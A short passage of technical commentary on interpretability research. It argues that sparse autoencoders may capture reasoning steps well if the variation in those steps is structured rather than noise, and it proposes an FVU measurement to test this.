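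This argument is weakest in assuming that the variation has no structure. Evenly spread random noise is about the worst case for a sparse dictionary, as Gao and colleagues found when they trained SAEs on it. Real reasoning may instead use a limited set of operations, such as assuming the opposite or checking a special case, each with its own direction. An SAE could then represent a step with a few latents and lose very little. Ma and colleagues present their theoretical model as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of real activations. Measuring the FVU on reasoning tokens that all contain the same cue would help distinguish structured variation from noise, because a dictionary that had learned only the cue would have an FVU close to 1.
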